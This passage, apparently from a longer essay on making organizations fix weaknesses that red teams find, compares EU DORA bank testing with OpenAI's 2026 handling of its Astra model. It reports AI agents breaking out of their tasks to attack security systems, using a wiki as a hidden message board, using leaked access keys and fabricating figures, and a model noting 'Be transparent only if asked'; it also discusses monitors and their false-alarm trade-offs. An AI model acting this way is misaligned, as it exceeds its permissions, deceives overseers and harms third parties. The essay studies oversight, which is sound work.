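Some of the TSA's vulnerabilities went unaddressed for months because no office was responsible for them. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, is designed to prevent this.

1. Authorities select firms, such as large banks, whose failure could damage the financial system. Each must undergo a "threat-led" test at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval.
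2. A red team studies who would be likely to attack the firm and how, then attacks its live systems for at least twelve weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test.
3. The red team and the firm's defenders each write a report, and replay the attack together.
4. The firm has eight weeks, once the authority has accepted those reports, to submit a repair plan. For every finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of not making the repair.
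5. The firm must have a way of checking that it has fully dealt with each weakness.

Suppose the red team reaches a bank's payment system through the forgotten account of an administrator who left years ago. The bank can close the account in a minute, but its plan must also explain why nobody closed it earlier and name someone to fix the process for closing accounts by a certain date. If the bank chooses to leave a weakness open, it must describe the risk in a document that its supervisor will read. That description is close to the written reason that separates a justified rejection from discounting.

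The last step is the weakest, because the firm checks its own repairs. The authority's certificate confirms that the test followed the rules, not that the weaknesses are gone. The next required test may be three years away and may use a different attack. Results are also confidential, so there is no public repair rate to compare with Project Zero's. An owner may also do nothing, as happened with some of the TSA's vulnerabilities.

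### Retests by the original team

FAA headquarters never sent its red team back to repeat the Frankfurt attack, so nobody learned whether the screeners' training had worked. A retest can show that a weakness was never fixed, as it did for the Pentagon program with 19 uncorrected weaknesses.

The original testers are well placed to check whether a repair works. They know details of the attack that may be missing from the written report, and they have no stake in declaring the repair a success. But they may miss the same problems they missed the first time, so a second team is useful if the organization can afford one.

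OpenAI does much of its retesting itself. It repeats jailbreaks from earlier rounds on each new model. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into a test of whether a model would work on its assigned task or attack the security systems around it. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none.

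The repair may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some flags may be false alarms, which would hide part of the improvement. Astra may also have recognized the trap, or its training may have covered very similar situations, as Anthropic's first attempt to train away blackmail did. Even if neither happened, 100 clean runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, by the same calculation as for the shuttle's safe flights.

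### Rules fixed before the result

When OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, the company had no rule for weighing their doubts against good scores and happy users. If managers set such a rule before they see the results, they have less room to choose a standard that gives the answer they want. Safety frameworks are the main attempt to do this in AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies several elements of these frameworks, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and a commitment to test in ways that don't underestimate what a model can do.

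OpenAI's handling of Astra is reasonable evidence that such rules can matter. The Critical rating required safeguards during development as well as before release, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. In September it also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before OpenAI's staff start using it. This improves on testing just before launch, since OpenAI's agents did their damage in July without any public release.

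Even when a company fixes a rule in advance, it can still be the one to judge whether it has complied. In one post on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it released the model two days later. The threshold determined that Astra needed strong safeguards, but OpenAI judged whether it had them. Companies can also write exceptions into their rules. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework as saying that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

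### A duty to show safety

The night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail. OpenAI took the opposite approach in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model because it "cannot rule out" a critical level of ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI applied the same principle to security alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The responders who let a test continue on 27 June had traced the alert to that test, but under the new rule they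 would have had to show that nothing was wrong.

The drawback is the number of false alarms. Suppose that 2 of every 100 such alerts are real, and that staff can clear 90% of the false ones in time. They will pause work about 12 times, and about 10 of those pauses will be unnecessary:

2 + 0.10 × 98 ≈ 12

Now suppose that staff may stop work only if they can prove the danger within 30 minutes, and that they manage this for half of the real alerts. They will pause once, and one real incident will continue. Ten needless pauses are worth accepting to prevent another Hugging Face break-in, but staff who have sat through dozens may begin to clear alerts too quickly. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

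Someone also has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. On 18 August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, and on 28 August it restarted the run. Ten days may have been enough, especially since the security work had begun in July. But this duty is only as demanding as the person who judges the evidence, and OpenAI both set the standard and decided that it had met it.

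### Reporting lines outside the product team

A separate reporting line helps when a tester's manager doesn't want to hear the finding. It would have been useful to the engineers in the "liars' club", who hid defects from the people running their projects.

AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, reviewed OpenAI's policy for raising concerns. It found that a revised version gave the compliance team a central role, which partly addressed AIWI's worry about conflicts of interest in the legal team. The revised version also made AI safety concerns a separate category, listed gaps in red-teaming as an example, and set up a review by subject experts and senior leaders. AIWI could not tell whether those experts came from inside or outside the company. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when it received the findings, so the review may not have caused the changes.

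These channels still end with the company's leaders, which is little help when the leaders are the obstacle, as they reportedly were when two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring. Government testers are more independent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Those findings didn't have to go through either company's management to reach a government. But the institute can't make a company fix anything, so its independence does more to get findings reported and believed than to get them acted on.

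### Public disclosure

Publicity can bring in people who have a reason to demand a fix, as it may have done when Shane Jones complained about Microsoft's image generator. OpenAI's disclosure rules have a similar origin. Outsiders revealed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and in early September 2026 the company confirmed the incident and promised a reporting framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category.

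*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the disclosure framework that OpenAI released on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misaligned behaviour, and the safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leaders.

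OpenAI published six incidents on the same day. In one, a model could not find earnings figures for a California county, tried to use access keys that other people had accidentally exposed online, and finally made up the numbers. In another, a model in training left notes for its later self, including "Be transparent only if asked". The incidents were embarrassing, and outsiders would probably not have discovered most of them, so the framework has already led OpenAI to disclose information it could have kept quiet.

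It differs from the EU's financial rules in several ways:

| | EU tests of financial firms | OpenAI's disclosure framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Required by law | Voluntary |
| Starting point | A scheduled attack by a red team | A case that an employee flags |
| Deadline | Eight weeks for a repair plan | Six or twelve business days for publication, longer for large investigations |
| Who sees the result | The authority | The public |

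OpenAI's deadlines are much shorter, but they are for disclosing problems rather than repairing them. The company is also free to withhold cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A bank that skipped its repair plan would have to answer to its supervisor.

The deadlines don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the six behaviours in the previous six months, but the earliest example dates from October 2025, about eleven months before publication.

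The slow track leaves a bigger gap. OpenAI says it will generally use this track for complex cases involving third parties, and it may publish a first notice before the investigation ends. Some delay is sensible, because a victim may need time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal both involved third parties, so the six- and twelve-day limits would probably not have applied to either.
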